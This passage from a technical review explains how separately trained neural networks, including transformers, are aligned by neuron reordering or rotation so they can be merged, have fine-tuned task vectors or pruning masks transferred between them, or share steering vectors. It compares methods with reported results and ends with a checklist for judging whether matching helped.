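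| Feed-forward neurons, and features within heads kept in their original order | 4.13 |
| Feed-forward neurons, and attention features without regard to heads | 3.97 |
| Feed-forward neurons, heads, and features within heads | 3.71 |

The best method reduced the barrier by 25%. At the midpoint, it cut pseudo-perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the hidden words, by a factor of almost seven. But with a loss barrier of 3.71, perplexity at the worst point was still about 40 times that of the parents. The standard errors were between 0.20 and 0.25 for the four methods that did any matching, so the differences between neighbouring rows are not reliable.

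Even after matching, the average correlation between paired features was at most 0.3, lower than the 0.4 that Jordan and colleagues typically found in image networks. Using more sentences made no consistent difference. Verma and Elbayad suspect that the kind of text matters more than the amount.

The best method left the residual stream unchanged, because reordering it made the merge worse. When they matched only the stream, the barrier rose from 4.95 to between 7.34 and 7.58, depending on which layers' features they used. They attribute this to having to use one order for the whole network, but giving each layer its own order, which changes what the model computes, was worse still (9.38). Rotating the stream was not an option either, because BERT normalises the stream itself after each addition and then scales each coordinate by its own learned factor. A general rotation would mix coordinates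 that have different factors.

They also fine-tuned the five models on eight language-understanding tasks and merged the resulting models. Matching lowered the barrier on six tasks, for example from 2.74 to 1.93 on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. It raised the barrier on the other two, from 0.61 to 0.72 and from 0.64 to 0.77. For several tasks, a blend with about 15% of one model had a lower loss than either parent, so the midpoint is not always the best place to merge.

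### Matching with a rotation

Theus and colleagues replaced the reordering of the stream with a rotation and eliminated the barrier for small vision transformers. They trained models with six layers and a 256-dimensional stream on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using four random seeds, and two six-layer versions of the language model GPT-2 on a collection of books. The weight matching has three steps:

1. Put all the weights that read from or write to the stream into a table, R_A for model A and R_B for model B, with one row for each coordinate of the stream. Find the rotation or reflection G that minimises ‖R_A − G R_B‖².
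2. Rotate B's weights with G. Compare every head in A with every head in B by the squared differences between their W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V products, and find the best one-to-one match. The products do not depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside each head.
3. Match the feed-forward neurons by their incoming and outgoing weights, as in Ainsworth and colleagues' method.

The first step is the Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution, unlike the search for the best reordering across many layers. As in activation matching, minimising the distance is the same as maximising a total similarity, here the sum of the products of corresponding entries of R_A and G R_B. If the singular value decomposition of R_A R_Bᵀ is U Σ Vᵀ, the best choice is G = U Vᵀ. The rotation and the neuron matching affect each other, so Theus and colleagues repeat the steps. The barrier stopped falling after about five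 rounds. When they allowed only reorderings of the stream, repeating the steps did not help significantly.

Their learned matching works like Ainsworth and colleagues', but it trains the rotation along with the pairings and blends the models with a random weight between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of averaging them equally. A separate version allowed only a reordering of the stream, to test whether the rotation matters. The table shows the loss barriers.

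| Method | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive merge | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Activation matching helped least on all three, reducing the barrier by 25%, 14% and 7%. This does not prove that comparing behaviour matches transformers worse than comparing weights. The activation matching used Verma and Elbayad's method, which only reorders neurons, while the weight matching could rotate the residual stream. The rotation step could also use activations, which would make the comparison fairer.

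The rotation matters, because without it the learned reordering was no better than weight matching on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, although weight matching needs neither data nor training. On CIFAR-100 the learned reordering had a slightly lower barrier, but the difference was within the standard errors.

### What the training adds

Theus and colleagues relied on a training signal to reach zero barriers. For the vision transformers, they trained the alignment on labelled images for five epochs, compared with 150 for training each original model. For GPT-2, they trained it for a quarter of an epoch, compared with five for the original training, and needed only text because the model's task is to predict the next word. This training could rearrange B's weights but not change what B computes, and the arrangement was optimized to make the blend work best. A low barrier from this method is therefore weaker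 evidence that the two models share features than a low barrier from aligning weights or activations alone.

The matches that Ito and colleagues learned did not carry over to a third model. Theus and colleagues merged only pairs of models, so it is unclear whether their rotations would.

However, the training left the pairings of heads and feed-forward neurons essentially as weight matching had set them. It changed only the rotation of the residual stream, mostly by less than 45 degrees in any direction. Training that started from weight matching brought the barrier to zero within one or two epochs, but without weight matching a barrier remained after 15. So the weights alone were enough to pair the neurons in these small models, and the data was needed mainly to refine the coordinates that all the layers share.

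A rotation can also connect streams of different widths, because a 256-dimensional vector can be mapped into a 512-dimensional space without changing its length. Theus and colleagues blended two vision transformers, one with a 256-dimensional stream and one with a 512-dimensional stream. The loss rose for blends near the smaller model, and they found blends without a barrier only closer to the larger one.

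Letting each neuron or head match a mixture of others often improved the model at the midpoint, but the transformed B no longer computed exactly what it had before.

### Models with billions of parameters

The models in these experiments were small. Judging by their dimensions, the vision transformers have about 3 million weights and the GPT-2 models about 45 million, more than half of them in the word embedding table. Li and Shen tested much larger public models. Their language models included pairs from the Pythia family, with one model trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. In each pair of vision transformers, only one model had first trained on a larger set of images.

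Their method, dual learned matching, differs from the earlier learned matching in three ways. It transforms both models instead of only B, trains the invertible maps inside each head, and does not train the pairings of heads and neurons. When they allowed those pairings to change, none changed. The table shows the barriers on ImageNet for the vision transformers and on Wikipedia text for Pythia.

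| Models | Naive merge | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, small | 6.58 | 6.58 | 2.18 | 1.11 |
| Vision transformer, large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Weight matching had removed most of the barrier for the small vision transformers, but here it did almost nothing and made two of the Pythia merges slightly worse. Size may be one reason, since Dravid and colleagues found that the share of Pythia neurons with a counterpart falls as the models grow. Another may be that the models in each pair here trained on different data, while the small ones had trained on the same data. The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

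Nearly all the improvement therefore came from training. Li and Shen removed parts of their method one at a time. For Pythia-160M, removing the trained maps for values and outputs doubled the barrier, from 0.18 to 0.37, while removing those for queries and keys made no difference. For the vision transformer they tested, both sets of maps mattered. They did not try the method with the feed-forward neurons left in their original order, so their results do not show how much matching the neurons contributed.

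Transforming both models instead of one helped. Li and Shen proved that transforming both is equivalent to transforming only B and then changing the coordinates of the merged model, which does not affect its output, so the benefit must come from easier training. The whole procedure took about a day on four graphics cards for the largest models. The same data and computation could also be used to fine-tune the plain average, but neither paper's tables include that comparison.

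### What a low barrier hides

The barrier remained low for the largest Pythia models, at 0.18 for 6.9 billion parameters. But the perplexities along the line, measured on Wikipedia text, suggest that this barrier makes the results look better than they are. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that the model chooses between, so lower is better.

| Share of the second Pythia-6.9B model in the blend | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
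|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive merge | 13.4 | 16.2 | 557.8 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| Dual learned matching | 13.2 | 9.7 | 15.7 | 9.8 | 13.0 |

After matching, the blends at 10% and 90% were about a quarter better than either original model. Combining two models may explain some of this gain, but a 10% share is unlikely to help so much. A more likely reason is that Li and Shen trained the transformations on Wikipedia text, so the blends also adapted to it. The loss at the midpoint was 0.18 higher than that of the original models, but 0.48 higher than that of the blends at 10% and 90%.

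Tests on other tasks support this. The table shows how often the Pythia-1B models answered multiple-choice questions correctly.

| Model | Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | Science (SciQ) | Easy school science (ARC-Easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.7% |
| Naive merge | 54.4% | 35.5% | 29.1% |
| Dual learned matching | 56.4% | 64.4% | 37.2% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the first test, which has two options per question, and about 25% on the others. The merged model kept much of the original's ability on SciQ but little on the other two tests. Li and Shen suggest that more training data might help, since they used only hundreds of millions of tokens and no examples of these tasks. For now, a low barrier on one kind of text is poor evidence that a merged language model has kept the abilities of the models it was made from.

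The results also varied between model families. Two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models had a barrier of 1.53, and the perplexity at the midpoint was 51.8, compared with about 11 for the original models. Two 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on quite different text collections had a barrier of 0.55. Li and Shen conclude that the results depend on training data, initialization and training details as well as size. Merging worked better for the largest vision transformer. Its ImageNet accuracy never fell below 69% along the line, compared with about 0.1% for the naive merge, but the original models reached 86% and 83%.

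### Models with several experts

Some large language models replace the feed-forward network in a layer with several, called experts. A small gate decides how much each expert contributes for a given token. With n experts, the layer computes

g₁(x) E₁(x) + … + gₙ(x) Eₙ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the weights gᵢ(x) come from applying softmax to the scores wᵢ · x + bᵢ. In a sparse version, only the experts with the highest scores take part.

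Two models may have learned similar experts in different orders, and the neurons inside each expert may also be in different orders. A merge has to match the experts first, because swapping a neuron in one expert with a neuron in another would change which inputs it responds to. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, do this in two stages:

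1. Match the experts, either by their gate weights or by their internal weights, and reorder the gate's scores in the same way.
2. Use weight matching to align the neurons inside each pair of experts.

To compare gates, they first subtract the average of the gate vectors wᵢ over all experts, because adding the same vector to every wᵢ does not change the softmax output. To compare internal weights, they need a measure that does not depend on the order of the neurons, such as AᵀA, where A holds an expert's incoming weights. Reordering the neurons with a permutation matrix P leaves it unchanged, since (PA)ᵀ(PA) = AᵀPᵀPA = AᵀA. They also prove that, apart from rare special cases, reordering the experts and shifting the gate are the only changes to the gating that keep the output the same. For the sparse version, this holds when at least two experts take part.

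They tested the method by replacing the feed-forward network in one layer of a pre-trained transformer with randomly initialized experts and training only the experts and their gate. Three training runs gave three models to merge. In small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, matching reduced the loss barrier to about 4% to 11% of its value under naive merging. Barriers were also low on ImageNet and two text collections, and when they replaced the feed-forward networks in all layers.

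The order of the experts mattered a lot. Tran and colleagues tried all 24 possible orders of four experts, aligning the neurons within each pair every time. Some wrong orders were almost as bad as a naive merge. The order they chose ranked between second and fifth on average, and its barrier was close to the lowest. Both ways of comparing experts worked about equally well.

These merges were much easier than merging two separately trained models. The frozen layers were identical in every model, so the models shared a residual stream from the start and no rotation was needed to align them. The results show how to match experts, but not whether the experts in two language models trained entirely separately would correspond.

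### The gap to deployed language models

The largest separately trained transformers in these experiments have about 7 billion parameters. Developers already merge much larger models that share a starting point. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging checkpoints saved during pre-training improved the performance of models with more than 100 billion parameters, including some mixture-of-experts models.

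Size alone therefore does not prevent merging. Song and Zheng call shared pre-training the most important reason why large language models can be merged by linear interpolation. But *Grow Up and Merge* (2025) found that merging models, each trained on a different language from a common base, was less effective than training one model on all the languages together. Larger merged models did better than smaller ones, and the merging method made a large difference.

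## Moving fine-tuned changes from one model to another

Someone may want only one skill that a model has learned. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a base model to classify scans, and the developer then releases a better base model with the same architecture. Fine-tuning the new model would take more computation than transferring the old fine-tuned changes to it, and the hospital may have deleted the scans to protect its patients' privacy.

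Write θ_A for the old base model, θ_A′ for its fine-tuned version and θ_B for the new base. The task vector is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights:

τ = θ_A′ − θ_A

The simplest transfer adds the task vector τ to the new base. Like a naive merge, this can fail when the two models order their neurons differently, because τ lists the changes in the order of model A's neurons. Suppose A computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and fine-tuning raises the outgoing weight of its first neuron, ReLU(x), from 1 to 2. This doubles the output for positive inputs, and τ is +1 for that weight and 0 for every other. Model B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so adding τ doubles its output for negative inputs instead. Swapping the two neurons' entries in τ before adding it puts the change in the right place.

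### Reordering the task vector

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, did this for transformers. Their method, TransFusion, needs no data:

1. Match the neurons of the old base A to those of the new base B by their weights.
2. Subtract the old base from its fine-tuned version to get τ.
3. Reorder the entries of τ according to the match, which gives π(τ).
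4. Add the result to the new base, multiplied by a scale α: θ_B + α π(τ).

The old base's weights never enter the new model. The match depends only on the two bases, so one match can be reused for every model fine-tuned from A. This assumes that fine-tuning does not change which neurons correspond. Sharma and colleagues made the same assumption when they merged models from two bases.

TransFusion matches feed-forward neurons as Ainsworth and colleagues did, but attention layers need an extra step because neurons from different heads must not mix. It first pairs whole heads by comparing the singular values of their query, key and value matrices. Reordering rows or columns does not change these values, so two heads can be compared before their coordinates are matched. It then matches the coordinates inside each pair of heads by their weights.

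Singular values may not distinguish heads well, since Ito and colleagues found them almost identical across separately trained networks. But pairing heads by singular values gave larger gains than keeping their original order on all three tasks where Rinaldi and colleagues compared the two. On one task, the gain was 3.6 points with pairing and 0.2 without.

The residual stream causes another difficulty. TransFusion can reorder the stream differently at each layer, and it adds a reordering to A's skip connections to preserve A's function. But B's skip connections pass the stream on as it is, so parts of the reordered task vector may still end up in the wrong positions.

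The main test used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which can classify images by comparing them with class names. The two base models had the same architecture (ViT-B/16) but different training data. Rinaldi and colleagues fine-tuned the old model on four tasks and transferred each task vector to the other at full strength (α = 1).

| | Satellite images (EuroSAT) | Textures (DTD) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | House numbers (SVHN) |
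|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base alone | 49.0% | 47.5% | 43.4% | 46.0% |
| Unmatched task vector | 41.4% | 47.4% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Reordered by optimal transport | 35.0% | 47.0% | 41.0% | 33.7% |
| Reordered by ordinary weight matching | 50.0% | 46.6% | 44.2% | 46.8% |
| TransFusion | 54.0% | 47.7% | 44.5% | 49.6% |

Matching prevented most of the damage but transferred little of the skill. The fine-tuned source models were more than 95% accurate on every task except textures, where they reached 75%. TransFusion recovered only about a tenth of the difference between the new base and a fine-tuned model on satellite images, and less on the other tasks.

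The reordered task vectors left the new model's other abilities almost intact. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other unusual pictures of common objects, the new base model scored 68.7%. The reordered vectors lowered that score by less than half a point, while the unmatched vectors for satellite images and house numbers each lowered it by about 16 points.

Transfers between text encoders raised accuracy by 2.5 to 6.5 points on four language tasks. But each task has only two possible answers, and accuracy after the transfer was still between 43% and 62%, so the result has little practical value.

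Rinaldi and colleagues got larger gains by using ten labelled images per class to learn a separate scale α for each layer. On satellite images, the gain from the reordered vector rose to 10.0 points, but most of it came from the scales, since the unmatched vector gained 7.9. On house numbers, the match was essential, as the reordered vector gained 10.5 points and the unmatched one lost 16.0.

### Rotating the task vector

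Reordering neurons may not be enough to align transformers, because the residual streams of two separately trained models can differ by a rotation. Several newer methods therefore rotate the task vector.

In *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025) learn the rotations from labelled examples. For each layer, they replace the change ΔW with Uᵀ ΔW U, and train U to lower the new model's loss, with a penalty that keeps U close to a rotation. They transferred changes to the attention layers from one CLIP model to another, using 100 labelled images for each of eight tasks. The new model alone averaged 51.8% accuracy. Adding the unrotated changes gave 51.5%, and adding the rotated ones gave 71.9%.

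However, fine-tuning the new base directly on the same images gave 72.9%, so the 100 images per task could have supplied nearly all of the gain without the old fine-tuning. But the transfer kept the tasks as separate vectors that one can add or remove. It also preserved the new base's accuracy on recognising cars (74.5%), which fell to 63.3% with direct fine-tuning.

THESEUS, a method that Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, introduced, calculates the rotations from activations. It runs the two bases on the same unlabelled inputs and records what each layer receives (X_A and X_B) and what it outputs (Y_A and Y_B), with one row per token. It then finds the rotations that minimise

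‖X_A R_in − X_B‖² and ‖Y_A R_out − Y_B‖²

Both have exact solutions, like the rotation in Theus and colleagues' weight matching. The transferred change for the layer is

τ_B = R_outᵀ τ_A R_in

From right to left, R_in converts B's input into A's coordinates, τ_A applies the change A learned in fine-tuning, and R_outᵀ converts the result back to B's coordinates. TransFusion's reordering is the special case where both matrices are permutations.

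Each layer can have its own rotations because, unlike in a merge, B's residual stream stays as it was. Each change therefore only has to suit the layer that receives it.

The matrices can also be rectangular, so THESEUS works between models of different widths. Rinaldi and colleagues transferred eight image tasks from a ViT-B/16 to a wider version. The wider model averaged 58.8% on its own, 64.6% after a transfer based on 32 images and 69.5% with 1,600. Fine-tuning it directly gave 90.4%. These results required labelled validation data to choose the scale α, but in a separate test the method also worked well at full strength.

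### Aligning activations and gradients

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, argue that THESEUS aligns the wrong quantity on the output side. Consider a layer that computes y = W x. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the output y, which shows how the loss would change if y changed. The gradient with respect to the weights is then g xᵀ. Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this at every step, so after T steps the layer's task vector is

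τ = −(η₁ g₁ x₁ᵀ + … + η_T g_T x_Tᵀ)

where η_t is the learning rate at step t. The input side of the task vector consists of activations, and the output side consists of gradients. Their method, BiCo, therefore finds R_in from activations, as THESEUS does, but finds R_out by aligning the gradients in the two bases. The formula for the transferred change stays the same. The argument is exact only for plain gradient descent, and in practice most fine-tuning uses optimizers that rescale each weight's update.

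Experiments by Son and colleagues support using rotations to move fine-tuned changes between models. They transferred eight image tasks between two ViT-B/16 models, using 100 labelled images per task to find the rotations. Without the transferred changes, the new base model averaged 62.2%.

| What the method aligned | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Input activations only | 61.2% |
| Output gradients only | 70.5% |
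| Input and output activations (THESEUS) | 69.0% |
| Input activations and output gradients (BiCo) | 79.7% |

BiCo needs labels to calculate the gradients, but it does not update any weights by training and has no scale to tune.

### Filtering the task vector without matching

GradFix, introduced by Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, transfers a task vector τ to a new base model without matching neurons. It calculates the gradient of the new model's loss on a few labelled examples. It then keeps only the entries of τ that have the opposite sign to the gradient, since changing a weight in that direction should lower the loss, and sets the others to zero.

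For example, suppose three entries of the task vector are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and the gradients for the same weights in B are −1, −2 and 0.5. Multiplying each entry by its gradient and adding the results estimates the change in loss. The whole vector gives −0.3 + 0.4 + 0.05, an estimated rise of 0.15, while the first entry alone gives an estimated fall of 0.3. The estimate is reliable only for small changes. When there are several examples, GradFix determines the sign of each weight's gradient by a vote across the examples.

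The entries that survive need not correspond to the same features in both models. Rinaldi and colleagues tested a variant that kept every entry's size but took its sign from the gradient, so the old fine-tuning determined only how much to change each weight and the new labelled images determined the direction. With one image per class, this variant averaged 64.2% on five tasks, compared with 64.5% for GradFix. Most of the directional information therefore seems to come from the new examples.

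The old sizes still appear to help, because fine-tuning the new base on the same images for the same number of steps reached only 59.9%. The advantage was larger on language tasks. In a transfer between two versions of T5 with 50 labelled examples per class, GradFix averaged 58.5% on five tasks, compared with 42.3% for few-shot fine-tuning.

### How reordering compares with its rivals

Three papers tested TransFusion against newer methods on the same pair of ViT-B/16 models, one trained on the DataComp-XL image collection and the other on LAION-2B. The table shows average accuracy when methods that need data got one image per class to align or filter the task vector.

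| Method | Data | GradFix paper (5 tasks) | THESEUS paper (8 tasks) | BiCo paper (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base alone | None | 54.4% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| Unmatched task vector | None | 54.8% | 60.6% | 54.2% |
| TransFusion | None | 55.7% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| GradFix | Labelled | 64.5% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| THESEUS | Unlabelled | – | 71.4% | 67.6% |
| BiCo | Labelled | – | – | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuning the new base | Full training set | 94.7% | 92.3% | 92.9% |

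TransFusion improved on the new base by only 1 to 2 points in all three papers, and every competing method beat it. With five images per class, BiCo reached 80.0%, closing more than half of the gap between the new base and full fine-tuning, while TransFusion closed about 5%.

The conflicting results for the unmatched task vector probably come from differences in its scale, α. The GradFix and THESEUS papers chose α on validation data, and a small enough α makes any task vector harmless. Son and colleagues added the vector at full strength. The two papers with eight tasks report different accuracies for the new base alone, so their gains are not directly comparable.

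The table does not prove that rotations are better than reorderings, because TransFusion was the only method that saw no data. The TransFusion paper suggests that matching neurons by activations might recover much of the lost performance. Comparing a reordering and a rotation calculated from the same activations would separate the effect of using data from the effect of using a rotation, but Kawamoto and colleagues did not compare their method with neuron matching. TransFusion is the only one of these methods that can be used without data, but a few dozen suitable inputs help far more than carefully matching the weights.

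### Rebuilding the change in a different architecture

Reordering cannot connect models with different numbers of layers, and moving a task vector between them requires some way of stretching or shrinking the source. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, avoid this by not moving the task vector. Their method, ARIADNE, measures what fine-tuning did to the source model's activations and finds new weights that have the same effect in the target:

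1. Pair each block of the target with the source block at about the same relative depth. A source block can serve several target blocks.
2. Run the source base, its fine-tuned version and the target base on the same inputs, and record the output of each block.
3. Find the rotation Q that best aligns the two bases' activations.
4. Subtract the source base's activations from those of its fine-tuned version and rotate the difference, D = (S′ − S) Q. This is the change that the target block should produce.
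5. Let H be the input to the last matrix in the target block. Find the change ΔW to that matrix that minimises ‖H ΔW − D‖² + λ‖ΔW‖², where λ discourages large changes.

The last step is ridge regression, which has an exact solution. The method changes only one matrix in each block and needs no labels to compute the change.

Rinaldi and colleagues transferred eight image tasks between ViT-B/16, which has 12 blocks, and the larger ViT-L/14, which has 24. The table shows average accuracy with ten batches of inputs.

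| Method | Small to large | Large to small |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| THESEUS | 75.6% | 66.9% |
| BiCo | 77.1% | 68.1% |
| ARIADNE | 84.5% | 79.0% |
| ARIADNE, aligned with gradients | 86.5% | 82.3% |

ARIADNE took 53 seconds for the transfer to the larger model, compared with more than half an hour for THESEUS and BiCo. Shifting every pair of blocks by one position reduced performance by at most about 2 points, but pairing early blocks with late ones reduced it by 7 to 8. The layers therefore only need to correspond roughly.

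ARIADNE's lead over BiCo may be smaller than the table suggests. In their paper, Son and colleagues transferred the same tasks between the same two kinds of model with 100 labelled images, and BiCo raised the average from 73.0% to 83.2%. That gain of 10.2 points is close to the 10.7 that ARIADNE achieved without gradients, but the two studies used different amounts of data and may have paired the 12 blocks with the 24 in different ways.

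Results for language models varied by skill. Rinaldi and colleagues transferred instruction-following from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 1.5 billion. The larger model's average score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, rose from 25.4% to 43.5%, higher than the fine-tuned source's 31.9%. But transferring mathematical reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion one raised accuracy on school-level problems by only 1.2 points, and transferring it to a smaller model raised accuracy by 0.9 points.

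One transfer can also carry several skills. Merging the eight image task vectors in the small model and then transferring the result raised the large model's average from 73.9% to 79.1% with the better of two merging methods. This took one fit instead of eight, but transferring each vector separately and using it on its own task gave a higher average of 84.5%.

### Reusing a pattern of deleted weights

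Matching can also transfer a pruning mask, which marks the weights to keep, from one network to another. Iterative magnitude pruning finds a mask by training a network, deleting the smallest 20% of its weights, resetting the rest to their values from early in training, and repeating. A network with only the remaining weights can often train to the accuracy of the full one, but finding the mask takes many rounds of training.

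*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* tests whether a pruning mask, which marks the weights to keep, can be reused on a second network. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks, A and B, separately on CIFAR-10. They reordered B's neurons to match A's by comparing weights, applied A's mask to B, then reset B's remaining weights and retrained them. B reached the full network's accuracy with as little as 7% of its weights, equivalent to 12 rounds of pruning. Without the reordering, A's mask failed at every level of pruning. With it, A's mask also worked at higher levels of pruning than deleting B's smallest weights in one go.

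This transfer tolerates more error than a merge because B retrains afterwards. The mask only has to mark connections that are useful for learning, and the exact weights can differ. However, the reordering has to come from the full networks. Weight matching failed to find a good order when run on two heavily pruned networks, even though the order from the full networks also worked for the pruned ones.

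### Steering vectors and flipped signs

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's residual stream while it runs, for example to make the model refuse fewer requests. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds also correspond to directions in the stream. When a new checkpoint has the stream's coordinates in a different order, researchers have to reorder the coordinates of these directions to match.

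*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that matching the order of coordinates is not enough to align many language models, because their signs can differ too. RMSNorm scales a vector by a factor that does not depend on the signs of its entries. A model that uses it therefore computes the same function if any coordinate of its residual stream changes sign, as long as the weights that read and write that coordinate also change sign. LayerNorm does not allow this because it first subtracts the mean. For example, it turns both (3, 1) and (3, −1) into (1, −1), so flipping the sign of the second input entry does not flip the sign of the second output entry.

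A general rotation of the stream, like the one Theus and colleagues used, would mix the coordinates, so a list of important coordinates would no longer be meaningful. Reordering the coordinates and flipping some of their signs is the most general rotation or reflection that keeps each coordinate separate.

Ordinary activation matching misses sign flips. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and B's are the same as A's with both signs reversed. Each coordinate in A then has a correlation of −1 with its counterpart in B.

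| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | −1 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | −1 |

The correct match has a total correlation of −2 and the wrong one has 0, so a method that maximises the total chooses the wrong one. Maximising the total of the absolute values, which are 2 and 0 here, gives the correct match, and each sign can then be read from the matched entry. This is still an ordinary assignment problem. Sweeney tested both methods on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, after reordering their coordinates and flipping random signs in a known way. Ordinary matching found about half of the correct partners, and the corrected method found all of them.

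Leaving out the signs can be worse than transferring nothing. A part of the update with the wrong sign is off by twice its size, so its squared error is four times its squared size. If half of the signs are flipped, the expected squared error is 2‖ΔW‖², compared with ‖ΔW‖² if the update is left out. Sweeney fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to judge whether film reviews were positive, then moved the change to a relabelled copy of the model. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 94.5%. After the transfer, accuracy was 94.4% with signs and 52.3% without them, no better than before fine-tuning. Steering vectors also kept almost exactly the same effect when they were moved with the correct order and signs.

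These tests used two copies of the same function, so an exact match existed. Sweeney also compared real checkpoints and found that between 96.2% and 100% of coordinates stayed in place in models fine-tuned from the same base, so the tools can usually move between such models without matching. For models from separate pre-training runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, a match over the whole stream failed on new inputs. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had stable partners, and the signs mattered for those. A coordinate-by-coordinate match therefore cannot transfer a typical steering vector between separately trained language models.

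A learned map between activations may do better. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) train a small network called MATCHA to predict one model's activations from another's on the same prompts. It predicts each layer from a blend of several layers of the other model, with weights that depend on the prompt. Restricting it to a single layer made the predictions worse. Across 42 pairings of seven language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, MATCHA predicted activations better than earlier methods. It also let researchers use a steering vector and a hallucination detector on models other than the one they had built them for. This approach doesn't change either model's weights, but the map has to run alongside the model.

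### What the target model keeps

A transferred change can be useful where a full merge would fail, because the target keeps its own weights. Li and Shen's naive merge of two large vision transformers classified almost no images correctly, whereas adding an unmatched task vector at full strength lowered accuracy by only about 8 points in Son and colleagues' test, though the two tests differed. Reducing α also moves the model back towards the new base, so a bad transfer need not lower accuracy if there is some labelled data for choosing α.

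Transferring fine-tuned changes can work with a much less accurate match between neurons than merging requires. A partial transfer can also shorten fine-tuning when the training data is available. Models that started from a THESEUS transfer matched, after 50 training steps, the performance that the new base model reached after 150.

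## Checking whether the matching helped

A merged model can work well for reasons that have little to do with matching. The networks may be wide enough to merge well regardless of neuron order, a correction applied after the merge may account for most of the performance, or the model may have learned from the data used to align it. A few extra evaluations, most of which take little compute, can distinguish between these explanations.

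| Compare the matched merge with | What this rules out |
|---|---|
| Each parent alone, on all the test data | A merge that is worse than keeping the better parent |
| The naive merge | Networks that merge well without matching |
| A merge with B's neurons in random order | A match that is no better than chance |
| The naive merge with the same variance repair and temperature calibration | A gain that came from the corrections |
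| The ensemble | Blaming the merge when the parents' knowledge does not combine well in the first place |
| One parent fine-tuned on the same extra data | A gain that came from the data and not from the other parent |

For two separately trained networks, randomly reordering one network's neurons before merging should work about as well as merging without matching, because the neurons are already in unrelated orders. If merging without reordering does clearly better, the networks probably share an undocumented ancestor. Trying several random orders also shows how much the results vary by chance. When Ito and colleagues merged VGG-11 networks without matching, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 6 points across three pairs, so testing only one pair could easily mislead.

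The easiest comparison to forget is a naive merge, without matching, that gets the same corrections. The thesis *Rethinking Model Re-Basin and Linear Mode Connectivity* argues that matching algorithms did not find the best neuron order and that corrections after the merge made them work. Ito and colleagues applied the same corrections to every merge of networks trained on the same data, including an inverse temperature fitted separately for each model on validation images.

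Comparing the result with a fine-tuned parent is most important when the alignment itself involves training. Kawamoto and colleagues' transfer, for example, performed slightly worse than direct fine-tuning on the same images.

If the parents learned different tasks, one overall score can hide how the merge affected each task. In Stoica and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, one parent and the weight-matched merge had about the same accuracy across all 100 classes. But when told which half of the classes each image came from, the parent was 83% accurate on the half it had learned and 25% on the other, while the merge was about 57% accurate on both. Ainsworth and colleagues also ask whether merging makes a model forget rare examples, and recommend auditing a merged model across the whole data distribution before using it.

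### How much of the lost accuracy matching recovers

A recovery fraction puts the most important comparisons into one number:

recovery = (matched − naive) / (parents − naive)

Here "parents" is the average of the two parents' scores. A recovery of 0 means matching did no better or worse than the naive merge, and 1 means the merged model is as good as its parents on average. A negative value means matching made the merge worse.

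Ito and colleagues' results for weight matching give two very different recovery values. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the parents averaged 86.7%, the naive merge scored 60.9% and the matched merge scored 80.4%, so matching recovered 19.5 of the 25.8 points lost in the naive merge, or 76%. For ResNet-20 networks 32 times wider than usual on CIFAR-100, the parents averaged 74.5% and both merges scored 61.4%, so the recovery is about zero. Calculating recovery from the calibrated losses gives nearly the same fractions.

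Two networks may still be mergeable when a matching method recovers none of the gap. On the same wide ResNets, searching for an order that keeps the two models apart recovered 90% of the gap. The parents' scores and the naive merge alone would not have shown that weight matching had chosen an unhelpful order.

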